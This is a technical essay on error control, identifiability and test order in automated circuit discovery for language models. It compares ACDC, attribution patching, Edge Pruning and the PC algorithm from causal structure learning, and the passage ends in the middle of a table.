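# Error control and identifiability in automated circuit discovery

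## Circuits, edges and the two ways a search can go wrong

Mechanistic interpretability research examines the inside of a neural network to explain how it computes its outputs. One of its main products is the circuit, a small set of the network's components and connections that accounts for one behaviour. The first researchers to describe circuits in language models picked out the connections by hand. Automated circuit discovery uses an algorithm to decide whether to keep each connection.

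The algorithm can make two kinds of mistake. It can keep a connection that the behaviour does not depend on, or remove one that it does depend on. Even a small language model has tens of thousands of connections, so a low error rate per connection can still leave a circuit made up mostly of wrongly kept connections. Statisticians have studied this kind of problem for decades, under the headings of multiple testing and causal structure learning (recovering a diagram of causes and effects from data). Most of them were not studying neural networks, and some of their results apply to circuit discovery better than others.

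### A network drawn as a graph

Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model, unfinished sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". The model puts most of its probability on two-digit endings above 32. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, shortened the prompt to "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" and called this the Greater-Than task. The usual score, the probability difference, is the total probability on years after the start year minus the total on the start year and earlier years. A perfect score is 1. GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts (standard deviation 0.193).

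GPT-2 small, a transformer like most current language models, has 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads, which move information between positions in the text, and one multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. The model's computational graph has these 144 heads and 12 MLPs as nodes, plus one node for the input and one for the output. Its edges run only from earlier nodes to later ones, so it is a directed acyclic graph.

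It may seem odd that a head in layer 2 has an edge to the MLP in layer 10, with seven layers in between. The reason is the residual stream, a running total to which every component adds its output. MLP 10 takes that total as its input, and the total is a sum of terms: the embedded input text, plus the output of each earlier head, plus the output of each earlier MLP. Each term counts as one edge. A head uses its input in three separate places, the query, the key and the value (roughly: what the head looks for, what each position offers for matching, and what the head copies). Every component in an earlier layer therefore has three edges into it. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) works out the total for GPT-2 small:

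| Kind of edge | Number |
| --- | --- |
| From one head to another | 28,512 |
| Between a head and an MLP or the input | 3,744 |
| Among the MLPs and the input | 78 |
| Into the output | 157 |
| Total | 32,491 |

Conmy and colleagues count 32,923. The difference of 432 is three edges for each of the 144 heads, which matches the links their graph draws from a head's query, key and value to the head itself. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* treats these links as placeholders, since cutting one amounts to knocking out the whole head. The total also depends on how finely one draws the graph. If every position in the text gets its own copy of each node, GPT-2 small has about 590,000 edges on indirect object identification (IOI), the task of identifying who receives something in a sentence. Meta's larger Llama-3-8B has more than 25 million, according to *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*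 (2025).

### Patching an edge

Researchers test whether an edge matters by interfering with it. Hanna and colleagues paired each clean prompt with a corrupted one in which the start year ends in 01. For "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", the corrupted prompt is "The war lasted from 1501 to 15", where 09 is as valid an ending as 18. In activation patching, researchers run the network on the corrupted prompt and save its internal values. They then run it on the clean prompt with one of the saved values pasted in, and measure how much the output changes. If the network now gives more probability to endings such as 09, the original value was carrying information about the 17.

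One can patch a node or an edge. Patching MLP 10 as a node changes what every later component receives from it. Patching only the edge from MLP 10 to the output changes one term in one sum, and layer 11 goes on receiving the clean value. Write Y(x) for the probability difference on a clean prompt x, and Y(x; e ← x′) for the same quantity when edge e carries the value it would have on the corrupted prompt x′. The effect of the edge on that pair of prompts is

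S(e, x, x′) = Y(x; e ← x′) − Y(x),

and the edge effect is the average of S over a distribution of prompt pairs. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, describe circuit discovery in these terms, as an attempt to estimate such averages from a finite sample and then to select edges by them.

The formula defines an edge's effect only once we specify which of the other edges carry clean values and which carry corrupted ones. In the simplest case, they are all clean. But in a search that has already removed 20,000 edges, those edges carry corrupted values, and an edge that seemed to have no effect while a backup route was working may now matter a great deal.

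Patching is also slow, because each edge needs its own run of the network. A popular shortcut, edge attribution patching (EAP), estimates all the effects together from gradients, but less accurately. Patching also needs suitable pairs of prompts. *Beyond Patching* (2026) notes that these are feasible to build for template sentences like the Greater-Than ones and substantially harder for natural text. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* gives the example of "Paris is a city in the country of" and the same sentence with "not" added. The extra word shifts everything after it by one position, so a patch would paste the value for "a" into the position of "city". The difficulty of building pairs is one reason so much circuit research uses template sentences.

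### What a circuit is for

A circuit is a subgraph of the computational graph that researchers consider responsible for a given behaviour. Hanna and colleagues built theirs by patching one path after another. A few attention heads in layers 5 to 9 pick out the start year, and the MLPs of layers 8 to 11 use it to raise the probability of later years. To check the circuit, they ran its paths on the clean prompt and the rest of the network on the 01 prompt. The probability difference was 0.727, about nine-tenths of the full model's. When they swapped the two prompts, it fell to −0.366.

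Explanation is one use of such a result. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) also list cases where safety work needs evidence from a model's internals, such as detecting intentions that its outputs do not show, or verifying that it lacks some capability, which behavioural tests cannot do. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) treats a circuit as the part of the model to edit when changing what the model knows. Which kind of error is more serious depends on the use. A spurious edge may lead someone to edit weights unrelated to the fact they want to change. When someone argues that a model has no hidden route to a behaviour, a missing edge is more serious because it invalidates the argument.

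The best-known automated search is ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), by Conmy and colleagues, which removes edges one at a time when doing so hardly changes the output. On the Greater-Than task, using 100 prompts, it kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, all of which earlier manual work had already found. Conmy and colleagues reconstructed a reference circuit of 262 edges from that manual work, so at face value the search included no spurious edges and missed 194.

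I would not lean on those two figures, but they do show the shape of the problem.

 

The reference circuit is itself uncertain. Conmy and colleagues left out most of the early connections into the heads' queries, which would otherwise have made up more than half of the circuit. They also warn that hand-made circuits probably include unnecessary edges and miss more important ones. The 68 also reflect only one setting of the search's threshold.

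### Error rates, for one edge and for thousands

ACDC compares an average change with a fixed threshold and runs no statistical test. We can apply the terms of hypothesis testing, which come from general statistics, to an edge once we state the hypothesis.

A hypothesis test on an edge starts from the null hypothesis that the edge effect is zero, or smaller than a margin chosen in advance. The analyst then works out how surprising the measurements would be if the null hypothesis were true. The randomness comes from which prompts were sampled, since the same patch on the same pair of prompts always gives the same number.

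In an invented example, patching an edge on 100 prompts lowers the probability difference by 0.004 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across prompts. The standard error of the average is 0.02/√100 = 0.002, so the average is two standard errors from zero. The p-value, about 0.05 here, is the probability of getting an average at least that far from zero if the true effect were zero. It is not the probability that the edge is spurious, which also depends on how many edges in the graph have no effect.

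Suppose the analyst keeps every edge with a p-value below 0.05. A false positive is a spurious edge, one that stays in the circuit although its effect is zero or below the margin. A false negative is a missing edge, one that the analyst drops although the behaviour uses it. Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a given size. The test would detect a true effect of 0.004 only about half the time with 100 prompts, but about 98% of the time with 400. But pasting in a different value nearly always changes the output a little, so with enough prompts almost every edge's effect would differ significantly from zero. The analyst therefore has to choose a margin that an effect must exceed for the edge to count as part of the circuit.

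Testing every edge this way raises the probability of at least one false positive, known as the family-wise error rate. For a circuit, this is the probability of keeping at least one spurious edge. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025), which concerns automated research in general rather than circuits, gives the standard formula. With m independent tests at level α and no real effects, the probability is 1 − (1 − α)^m. At the 5% level, that is 64% for twenty tests and over 99% for a hundred. Edges in one network are not independent, so the formula is only a guide, but the expected number of false positives can be calculated without assuming independence. If 262 edges of GPT-2 small mattered for Greater-Than, the other 32,229 did nothing, and the test caught every edge that mattered, then about 1,600 edges that did nothing would also pass at the 5% level,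 and they would make up about 86% of the circuit.

The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of kept edges that are spurious. If R is the number of edges kept and V the number of spurious ones among them, the FDR is the expected value of V/max(R, 1). An analyst who holds it at 10% accepts roughly seven spurious edges in a circuit of 68. Holding the family-wise error rate at 5% is much stricter, because at least 19 searches in 20 must then contain no spurious edges. This lowers power, so the search misses more edges. Neither rate counts missing edges, so an empty circuit has an FDR of zero.

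### Sampling error, identifiability and choice of target

Error rates of this kind concern sampling error, that is, whether new prompts from the same source would give the same edges. Méloux and colleagues measured edge effects exactly in GPT-2 small and found that the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half the mean. Averages over small samples will therefore vary, and edges near the threshold will drop in and out of the circuit, though using more prompts reduces this variation.

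A circuit is identifiable if unlimited data and the stated criteria would single it out as the only answer. If two routes each carry the start year to the late MLPs, and either is enough alone, a search for the smallest subgraph that reproduces the output can return either one. Both meet the criterion, so more prompts would not determine which to choose. The effect of a single edge has one value for a given distribution of prompts, kind of patch and state of the other edges, and enough data will estimate it precisely. The ambiguity arises when the search uses these effects to choose a set of edges. Méloux and colleagues note that circuits which change from run to run are consistent with non-identifiability but do not prove it, because noise can have the same result.

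The edges a search finds also depend on the target, which is the effect one chooses to measure. Instead of using the 01 partner, one could take the corrupted values from a random Greater-Than prompt. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* pairs a conflict that began in 1889 with a deal that began in 1547. The noun and the century now change along with the last two digits, so edges that carry the century can show an effect that would never appear with the 01 prompts. Neither list of edges is wrong, because the two comparisons measure different effects. The same applies when the output measure changes.

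Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, distinguish the variation caused by drawing a new batch of prompts from that caused by rephrasing them. The first is sampling error, and they report that a better estimator can reduce it substantially. Rephrasing changes the distribution of prompts, and therefore the quantity being estimated. They find that different templates tend to activate different circuits, so collecting more data from a single template would not reveal this variation.

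### Two meanings of faithfulness

Interpretability researchers and causal-discovery theorists use the word "faithfulness" for different things. Circuit faithfulness is how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model's output; the score of 0.727 against 0.817 for the hand-made Greater-Than circuit is one measure of it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), reviewing earlier work, points out that the figure depends on how one disables the rest of the network. A circuit can contain most of the right components and still have low faithfulness. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found nodes had a circuit faithfulness of 51% for Greater-Than and 0% for IOI.

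In causal discovery, the faithfulness condition is the assumption that no causal influences exactly cancel out. Suppose a head raises the probability of later years through its direct edge to the output and lowers it by the same amount through MLP 11. Patching an edge into that head would not change the output, so a search based on changes in the output would remove the edge, even though the head responds to it. The faithfulness condition fails here, but circuit faithfulness can still be perfect because the circuit gives the same output without that edge.

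## The pruning search as a sequence of tests

ACDC compares an average with a threshold. This resembles a hypothesis test, but it comes without the error rates a test would have. Each decision also changes the network that the search uses to make the next one.

### The algorithm, step by step

Conmy and colleagues start from the computational graph G, a set of clean prompts xᵢ, a corrupted partner xᵢ′ for each, and a threshold τ above zero. ACDC prunes a subgraph H. To run H, it gives the network the clean prompt while every edge outside H carries its value from the corrupted prompt. It then compares the resulting next-word probabilities with the full network's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For probability distributions p and q this is

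D_KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p log(p/q),

which is zero when the two agree and grows as q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under p. If the full network is certain of one name and the subgraph splits its probability evenly between two, the divergence is log 2, or 0.69. D_KL(G ‖ H) stands for the average over all the prompts. The search then runs as follows:

1. Set H equal to G, so that the divergence is zero.
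2. Sort the nodes in reverse topological order: the output comes first, and every node comes before the nodes that feed into it.
3. Take the next node v and go through its parents, the nodes w with an edge into v.
4. Remove the edge w → v temporarily. Call the result H_new and run it on all the prompts.
5. If D_KL(G ‖ H_new) − D_KL(G ‖ H) < τ, make the removal permanent by replacing H with H_new. Otherwise put the edge back.
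6. After the last node, return H.

Suppose τ is 0.02 and earlier removals have brought the divergence to 0.120. Removing the next edge raises it to 0.131, an increase of 0.011, so the search removes that edge. Removing the one after that would raise it to 0.155, an increase of 0.024, so the search keeps that edge, and it never revisits either decision.

Published descriptions of step 5 differ. Conmy and colleagues' signed rule also removes an edge if doing so brings the output closer to the full network's. Barez and colleagues state the rule with an absolute value, which keeps any edge whose removal changes the score by τ or more in either direction. Conmy and colleagues tried an absolute rule on IOI, using the difference between the network's raw scores for the two names instead of the divergence. It recovered the known circuit less well than the signed rule did. *CircuitKIT* (Seth, Gosalia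 and colleagues, 2026), a software library for circuit analysis, describes ACDC as removing an edge whenever the score stays within a tolerance of the full model's value. Taken literally, that rule limits the total damage, whereas Conmy and colleagues' rule limits only the damage from each step.

### A cut-off without an error rate

Step 5 omits two things that determine how reliable a decision is. One is the variation across prompts. ACDC treats an edge that raises the divergence by 0.014 on every prompt the same as an edge that raises it by 0.7 on one prompt in fifty, because the average is the same. A new sample of fifty prompts would quite often contain no prompt on which the second edge has an effect.

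The number of edges is missing as well: the rule is the same whether the search tests 300 edges or 30,000. (Corrections for the number of tests have their own section below.)

Some later methods adapt the cut-off to the data. *APP* (2025), which patches paths between attention heads, keeps a head when its average effect differs from those of the other heads by a set number of standard deviations. But this standard deviation measures how much effects vary between heads, not how much any one head's effect would change with new prompts.

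*Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reports that averaging over 10 to 100 samples typically gives stable performance. The edges can still be unstable, though, because replacing one weak edge with another can leave the circuit's score unchanged.

### Turning τ into a test

The test needs only numbers that ACDC already computes. For prompt i, let

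dᵢ = D_KL(G(xᵢ) ‖ H_new(xᵢ, xᵢ′)) − D_KL(G(xᵢ) ‖ H(xᵢ, xᵢ′)).

This is the increase in divergence on that prompt when the edge goes. The left-hand side of ACDC's rule is the mean of these differences, d̄. Write μ for the mean over the whole distribution of prompts, which the sample only estimates. The null hypothesis is that μ is at most τ, meaning that the edge is too weak to count. With n prompts and a standard deviation s among the dᵢ, the usual one-sided statistic is

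t = (d̄ − τ) / (s/√n).

For 50 prompts and a 5% error rate, the analyst keeps the edge only if t exceeds about 1.68, whereas ACDC keeps it whenever t is zero or more. If an edge's true mean equals τ, ACDC therefore keeps it about half the time, which is an error rate near 50% when ACDC is treated as a test of this hypothesis.

In an invented example, τ is 0.010 and two edges each have a mean increase of 0.014 over 50 prompts. The first has a standard deviation of 0.01, which gives t = 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.003. The second has a standard deviation of 0.03, which gives t = 0.9 and a p-value of about 0.18. ACDC keeps both, and the test keeps only the first.

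This null hypothesis makes removal the default, so it guards against spurious edges. Someone more concerned about losing real edges should instead assume that μ is at least τ and remove the edge only if t falls below −1.68. When t is between the two limits, the prompts don't provide enough evidence to tell whether μ is above or below τ. ACDC still keeps or removes the edge in that case, because it has no third option.

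This is textbook statistics applied to circuits; Conmy and colleagues did not run such a test. The figure of 1.68 depends on d̄ being roughly normally distributed, which is doubtful if a few prompts produce most of the increase. The result also applies only to prompts like the ones sampled. Conmy and colleagues' IOI experiments used 50 examples of a single template, so even a perfect test on them would cover only that template.

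### Why zero is the wrong null hypothesis

The null hypothesis above includes a margin, τ, because patching almost any edge has some effect, however small. Patching the edge w → v replaces one term in the input to v, and v's output, along with everything computed from it, varies continuously with that input. For the effect to be exactly zero, the clean and corrupted terms must be identical, or the later layers must cancel the difference exactly. Identical terms occur at positions before the first word on which the two prompts differ, because GPT-2 passes information only forwards, but they are rare after that word.

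At the start of the search H equals G and the KL divergence is zero, its lowest possible value. Any change to the output raises it, so the first edge has a positive mean effect if patching it alters the output on even one prompt that the distribution can produce.

With 100,000 prompts, even an effect one hundredth the size of its standard deviation is 3.2 standard errors from zero, so a test of whether the effect is zero would keep the edge.

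The circuit found depends heavily on the size of the margin. On IOI, Conmy and colleagues show circuits for τ = 0.0575 and τ = 0.00398, a fourteenfold difference. The circuit for the larger τ contains only heads from the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. The circuit for the smaller τ has 443 edges and includes several heads that those researchers had not reported.

### Each decision changes the next test

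ACDC's hypotheses depend on the data, whereas in an ordinary set of tests the analyst fixes the hypotheses before looking at the data. The test at step j measures how much an edge matters in the subgraph left by the first j − 1 decisions. If one of those decisions had gone differently, the test would measure a different quantity for the same edge.

A wrong removal can also lead the search to remove many other edges. For example, an attention head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small has 76 outgoing edges. Once the search has removed all of them, nothing that enters the head can reach the output. The head's 354 incoming edges then have an effect of exactly zero, so ACDC removes them all. This is the main case in which an exact zero does occur. If the search removed the last outgoing edge by mistake, it also wrongly removes all the incoming edges that the behaviour uses.

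Wrongly keeping an edge has the opposite effect. The head stays connected, so the search has to test its 354 inputs, and each test is another chance to keep a spurious edge. The number of real tests depends on the results of earlier ones, so one cannot just use 32,491 as the number of tests in a multiple-testing formula.

The search also uses the same prompts for every test. It accepts removals that do little harm on those prompts, so H will tend to fit them better than new ones. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024), Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues noted that earlier work evaluated circuits on the examples used to find them, and they split their own data into training, validation and test sets. Conmy and colleagues did use held-out data in one experiment, on a task called induction, where a small model continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Scoring the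 finished circuit on held-out prompts keeps the reuse from inflating its score, but does not correct the decisions that produced the circuit. Correcting those would require fresh prompts for each test and about four runs of the network per edge, where ACDC needs one: the full model on the clean and on the corrupted prompts, then H, then H_new.

Even without fresh prompts, more precise averages take much longer to compute. Halving a standard error requires four times as many prompts, and Bhaskar and colleagues found that ACDC on IOI took 5.2 hours with 200 prompts and 11.3 hours with 400.

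### How much damage the removals can do together

Each removal raises the divergence by less than τ, which gives a limit on the total. Let H₀ = G be the starting graph and H_k the subgraph after k removals. The divergence starts at zero, so its final value is the sum of the changes along the way:

D_KL(G ‖ H_k) = Σⱼ [D_KL(G ‖ Hⱼ) − D_KL(G ‖ Hⱼ₋₁)] < kτ.

This limit is proven and holds exactly for the prompts used in the search, but it is too loose to be useful at the scale of a language model. When Conmy and colleagues ran ACDC on IOI with τ = 0.00398, it removed 32,480 edges, so the limit on the divergence is 32,480 × 0.00398, or about 129. Even a model that gave every token in GPT-2's vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8.

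The Greater-Than search that kept 68 edges used the probability difference instead of the KL divergence, with τ = 0.01585. By the same argument, this threshold allows the roughly 32,900 removals to lower the score by up to 521 in total, although the score only ranges from −1 to 1. To guarantee that the KL divergence rises by less than 0.1 in total over 32,000 removals, τ would have to be about 0.000003.

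Actual losses are far smaller. Conmy and colleagues report them for a four-layer model that fills in argument names in the documentation of Python functions, and whose graph has 1,377 edges:

| τ | Edges kept | Edges removed | Limit kτ | Measured divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.005 | 258 | 1,119 | 5.6 | 0.33 |
| 0.095 | 34 | 1,343 | 128 | 1.2 |

The limit is loose because many removals, such as those of edges into a disconnected head, leave the divergence unchanged, and some even lower it. But 1.2 is well above 0.69, the value for an even split between two options, and no single step in that search raised the divergence by as much as 0.1. If the cap applied to the total, as in Seth and colleagues' description, the increases could not accumulate in this way. The edges tested first would then use up most of the allowance, and the order of the search would probably matter even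 more.

### The order of the parents

The order of the tests affects the result. Reverse topological order places each node before the nodes that feed into it, but a node's parents can come in any order, and heads in the same layer have no natural sequence. Conmy and colleagues treat the order of the parents as a hyperparameter, which the user chooses. They normally went from higher-numbered heads to lower-numbered ones, but on the induction task they found that going from lower to higher was important for getting better results. Head numbers are only labels, so nothing about the network's computation favours either order.

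Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, ran ACDC repeatedly on IOI in GPT-2 small with τ = 0.00398, changing only the order of the heads within each layer. The circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run, while 608 appeared in at least one. When they replaced the removed values with zeros instead of values from corrupted prompts, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, with 302 in every run and 6,951 in at least one. Adding runs can only shrink the set of edges common to all of them, so the measured overlap depends on the number of runs. Still, the results show that τ and the data do not by themselves determine which circuit ACDC returns.

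This is probably because some components can substitute for one another, so the search drops whichever it tests first and must then keep the other.

### Scoring every edge before choosing

One way to avoid this problem is to measure all the edges in the same network and only then decide which to keep. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, did so with edge attribution patching (EAP). For an edge from u to v, let z be the output of u on the clean prompt and z′ its output on the corrupted one. EAP estimates the effect of patching the edge as

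(z′ − z) · ∇ᵥL,

where ∇ᵥL is the gradient of the chosen score L with respect to the input of v, taken on the clean prompt. In other words, it multiplies the size of the change by the slope at the starting point. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every edge at once. Syed and colleagues average it over prompt pairs, sort the edges by absolute value and keep the top k.

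The order of the edges doesn't affect their scores, because each edge is scored with all the others intact. For the same reason, the scores cannot measure how edges interact once most of the network carries corrupted values. Taking the top k edges is also not a test, because it always returns k edges, even if none of them matters. The difference between the scores of edge k and edge k + 1 may be smaller than the noise in either score.

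The slope can also be a poor estimate of the patching effect. On the Python documentation task, EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true patching effects (R² = 0.27), and they were too large on the edges that Syed and colleagues examined closely. EAP cannot use the KL divergence as its metric, because the divergence is at its minimum when the network runs unaltered on the clean prompt, so every gradient is zero. Yet EAP's rankings recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks. Syed and colleagues suggest running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges, which improved their results, but running both on the same prompts selects edges twice on the same noise.

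EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), from *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, averages the gradient at several points on the straight line between the corrupted and clean input embeddings (the vectors that represent the words). Five points are enough in practice. The gradient of the KL divergence is not zero at these blends of the two inputs, so EAP-IG can use it.

The paper also replaces top-k selection with a search that starts from the output and repeatedly adds the highest-scoring edge leading into a node already in the circuit. Every component then has a path to the output, though not necessarily one from the input. Top-k selection can leave components with no path to the output or from the input, and these must be removed afterwards. On a subject–verb agreement task, this removal left no edges in EAP circuits that began with 100 and 200. The new selection is sequential again, but a bad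 choice no longer alters the scores of the other edges.

Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, optimizes all edges together instead of scoring each one separately. It gives each edge a mask value m between 0 and 1 and feeds the next component m times the clean value plus (1 − m) times the corrupted one. The network's weights stay frozen while gradient descent adjusts the masks to keep the KL divergence low, and a penalty pushes the masks towards a target level of sparsity. The method then rounds each mask to 0 or 1, at a cut-off chosen so that the share of edges kept matches the average mask value. Edges can influence one another during this process, and a mask that falls early can rise again, whereas ACDC never restores an edge it has removed. The resulting circuit still depends on the random start. Across twelve seeds, pairs of circuits for IOI and Greater-Than mostly had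 a Jaccard index between 0.5 and 0.7.

| Method | Other edges during measurement | Ranking | Selection | Statistical test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACDC | As earlier decisions left them | None | Edge by edge, at τ | None |
| EAP | All clean | By absolute score | Top k | None |
| EAP-IG | All intact, on blended inputs | By absolute score | Outwards from the output, up to n edges | None |
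| Edge Pruning | Partly masked, all changing together | Final mask values | Rounding at a cut-off | None |

On IOI, with 200 prompts and circuits of equal size, EAP took 21 seconds and Edge Pruning took 46 minutes. The circuits' divergence from the full model was 3.47 for EAP, 0.92 for ACDC and 0.25 for Edge Pruning. Bhaskar and colleagues also applied Edge Pruning to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.88 million edges and would require millions of runs with ACDC.

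These methods date from 2023 and 2024, and researchers still use all of them. Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default in their library and list EAP and ACDC among the methods they have tested on several families of models. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes EAP-IG as generally the strongest automated method on MIB, a benchmark for circuit discovery. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses ACDC, EAP-IG and Edge Pruning, and *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) applies learned edge masks to speech models. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) sets the size of its EAP and EAP-IG circuits by the number of edges that ACDC keeps, between three and ten, so the choice of τ affects all three methods.

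## What the PC algorithm guarantees and which of its conditions hold in a network

ACDC starts with every edge and removes edges one at a time. By 1993, Peter Spirtes, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines had described a similar search, the PC algorithm, for recovering causal graphs from data. The algorithm has been proved correct under certain conditions, but the proofs concern random variables observed without intervention, so they apply to circuits only by analogy.

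### The algorithm on four variables

Suppose a gardener notes each morning whether it rained (R), whether the sprinkler ran (S), whether the path is wet (W) and whether it is slippery (L). Rain and the sprinkler are independent, each of them wets the path, and a wet path is slippery. The true graph is therefore R → W ← S with W → L, but the algorithm has only the notes. As Colombo and Maathuis (2012) describe it in *Order-independent constraint-based causal structure learning*, it takes three steps:

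1. Join every pair of variables with an undirected edge. Here that gives six edges.
2. Delete the edge between two variables if they are independent given some set of other variables. Try the empty set first, then single variables, then pairs, always choosing from the current neighbours of one of the two. R and S are independent outright, so R–S goes. Once we know whether the path is wet, rain adds nothing about slipperiness, so R–L goes, and S–L goes for the same reason.
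3. Orient what remains: R–W, S–W and W–L. R and S became independent without conditioning on W. If W were their common cause, or a link in a chain between them, they would have been dependent, so both arrows must point into W. An arrow from L into W would have made R and L independent without conditioning on W, which they were not, so the last arrow is W → L.

The data usually don't determine the direction of every arrow. If the gardener had never recorded the sprinkler, the edges R–W and W–L would remain, and R → W → L, R ← W ← L and R ← W → L would fit equally well, because in each graph R and L are dependent but independent given W. Graphs that imply the same conditional independences are Markov equivalent, and PC returns the whole equivalence class.

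### What each decision rests on

A rule called d-separation links a graph to its independences. A collider on a path is a variable where two arrows meet, like W between R and S. A set of variables blocks a path if it contains a non-collider on that path, or if the path has a collider and the set contains neither that collider nor any of its descendants. A set d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them. The empty set d-separates rain and sprinkler, but {L} does not, because L is a descendant of W. If the morning is slippery and it hasn't rained, the sprinkler probably ran.

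Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, set out the three assumptions used in the proofs. Causal sufficiency means that every common direct cause of two variables in the graph is also in the graph. The Markov assumption is that each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, which implies that d-separated variables are independent. Faithfulness is the converse, that every conditional independence in the data follows from the graph. If all three hold and every independence test gives the right answer, PC returns exactly the equivalence class that contains the true graph.

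Deleting an edge correctly requires more assumptions than keeping one. Spirtes and Zhang show this for a slower variant of PC that tries every possible conditioning set. The edges it keeps are correct under the Markov assumption alone, but its deletions also require adjacency-faithfulness, the part of the faithfulness condition under which two directly connected variables are dependent whatever other variables one conditions on. This is necessary because the algorithm deletes an edge after a single finding of independence.

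As a shortcut, PC conditions only on current neighbours, so wrongly deleting one edge can make it wrongly keep another. *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control* (Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with four variables. X₁ influences X₃ both directly and through X₂, and the two influences cancel. The same is true of X₁'s influences on X₄. PC therefore finds X₁ independent of both X₃ and X₄ and deletes two real edges. To remove the edge between X₃ and X₄, it would have to condition on X₁ and X₂ together, but X₁ is no longer a neighbour of either, so it never runs that test. Even with unlimited data, the resulting graph lacks two real edges and has a spurious one.

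### How much data is enough

With real data, PC replaces each question about independence with a hypothesis test. For normally distributed variables, Kalisch and Bühlmann (2008), in *Estimating high-dimensional directed acyclic graphs with the PC-algorithm*, use the partial correlation r, the correlation that remains after adjusting for k other variables. With n observations and a 5% level, PC deletes the edge when

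√(n − k − 3) · |½ log((1 + r)/(1 − r))| ≤ 1.96.

The PC algorithm deletes an edge when a test fails to find dependence, so a test with little power removes real edges. With 103 observations and no conditioning variables, the test treats any correlation below about 0.19 as zero.

Kalisch and Bühlmann prove that the probability of recovering every edge correctly (ignoring direction) tends to 1 as n grows, under these conditions:

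- The data are Gaussian and satisfy the faithfulness condition.
- The number of variables grows no faster than some fixed power of n, so it may far exceed n.
- The largest number of neighbours of any variable grows more slowly than n, by at least some fixed power.
- Every partial correlation that is not zero exceeds a bound in absolute value. The bound may shrink as n grows, but more slowly than 1/√n. All partial correlations also stay clear of 1.

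The lower bound on the partial correlations makes this a form of strong faithfulness, which rules out any exact or near independence that the graph does not imply. The significance level used in the proof depends on that bound, which nobody knows in practice.

Robins, Scheines and colleagues (2003), in *Uniform consistency in causal inference*, explain why the ordinary faithfulness condition is too weak to guarantee anything at a given sample size. In their example, smoking X affects disease Y with strength b, and an unobserved factor Z affects X with strength a and Y with strength c. The covariance of X and Y is b + ac. With b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, it is exactly zero, although smoking has a large effect. The faithfulness condition rules out this case but allows b = 0.73. The correlation is then 0.01, and a test at the 5% level would need about 40,000 observations to detect it half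 the time. Values of b closer to 0.72 need even more. The condition therefore allows pointwise consistency, which means that some sample size is enough for each distribution, but not uniform consistency, which would require one sample size to be enough for all of them.

Strong faithfulness often failed in the simulations that Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2012) report in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*. They generated 10,000 random graphs for each setting, with edge strengths drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and counted a failure when some partial correlation that should have been clearly non-zero was smaller in magnitude than λ. For ten variables with two neighbours each on average, about 90% of the graphs failed at λ = 0.01 and about 70% at λ = 0.001. With a fixed number of variables and n observations, the relevant λ is on the order of 1/√n, so 0.01 corresponds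 to roughly 10,000 observations.

They also prove lower bounds on the failure rate. For a tree with p variables, the rate is at least 1 − (1 − λ)^(p−1), which is 63% for 100 variables at λ = 0.01. When two variables are connected by eight parallel routes, each through one intermediate variable, the bound exceeds 99.9% at the same λ. Making every edge strong greatly lowers the failure rate in trees but hardly lowers it with parallel routes, because strong influences can cancel as easily as weak ones. A transformer also has many parallel routes, but these percentages do not apply to it because its weights come from training and are not random draws.

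### Removing the effect of test order

With perfect information, PC gives the same answer whatever order it tests in, but with real data the answer depends on the order because each deletion changes which conditioning sets it tries next. Colombo and Maathuis ran it on measurements of 5,361 genes in 63 yeast samples, using 25 random orderings of the genes. Each run returned about 5,000 edges. About 1,500 of them appeared under every ordering, while about 2,000 appeared under at most half of the orderings.

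PC-stable fixes each variable's list of neighbours at the start of a round, which consists of all tests with the same number of conditioning variables. Deletions change the lists only when the next round begins. As a result, the undirected edges provably do not depend on the order in which the variables are processed. Individual tests can still be wrong, but their errors do not vary with that order.

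Other variants of PC control the false discovery rate, including the one in *Estimating and Controlling the False Discovery Rate of the PC Algorithm* (Strobl, Spirtes and Visweswaran, 2016).

### The conditions, one by one, in a network

Much of what makes causal discovery hard is absent from circuit search.

| What PC assumes or must work out | In a network under patching |
| --- | --- |
| Causal sufficiency | Holds: the computational graph includes every component, and patching sets a value directly |
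| Direction of the edges | Known from the architecture |
| Markov assumption | Holds: each component computes its output from its listed inputs |
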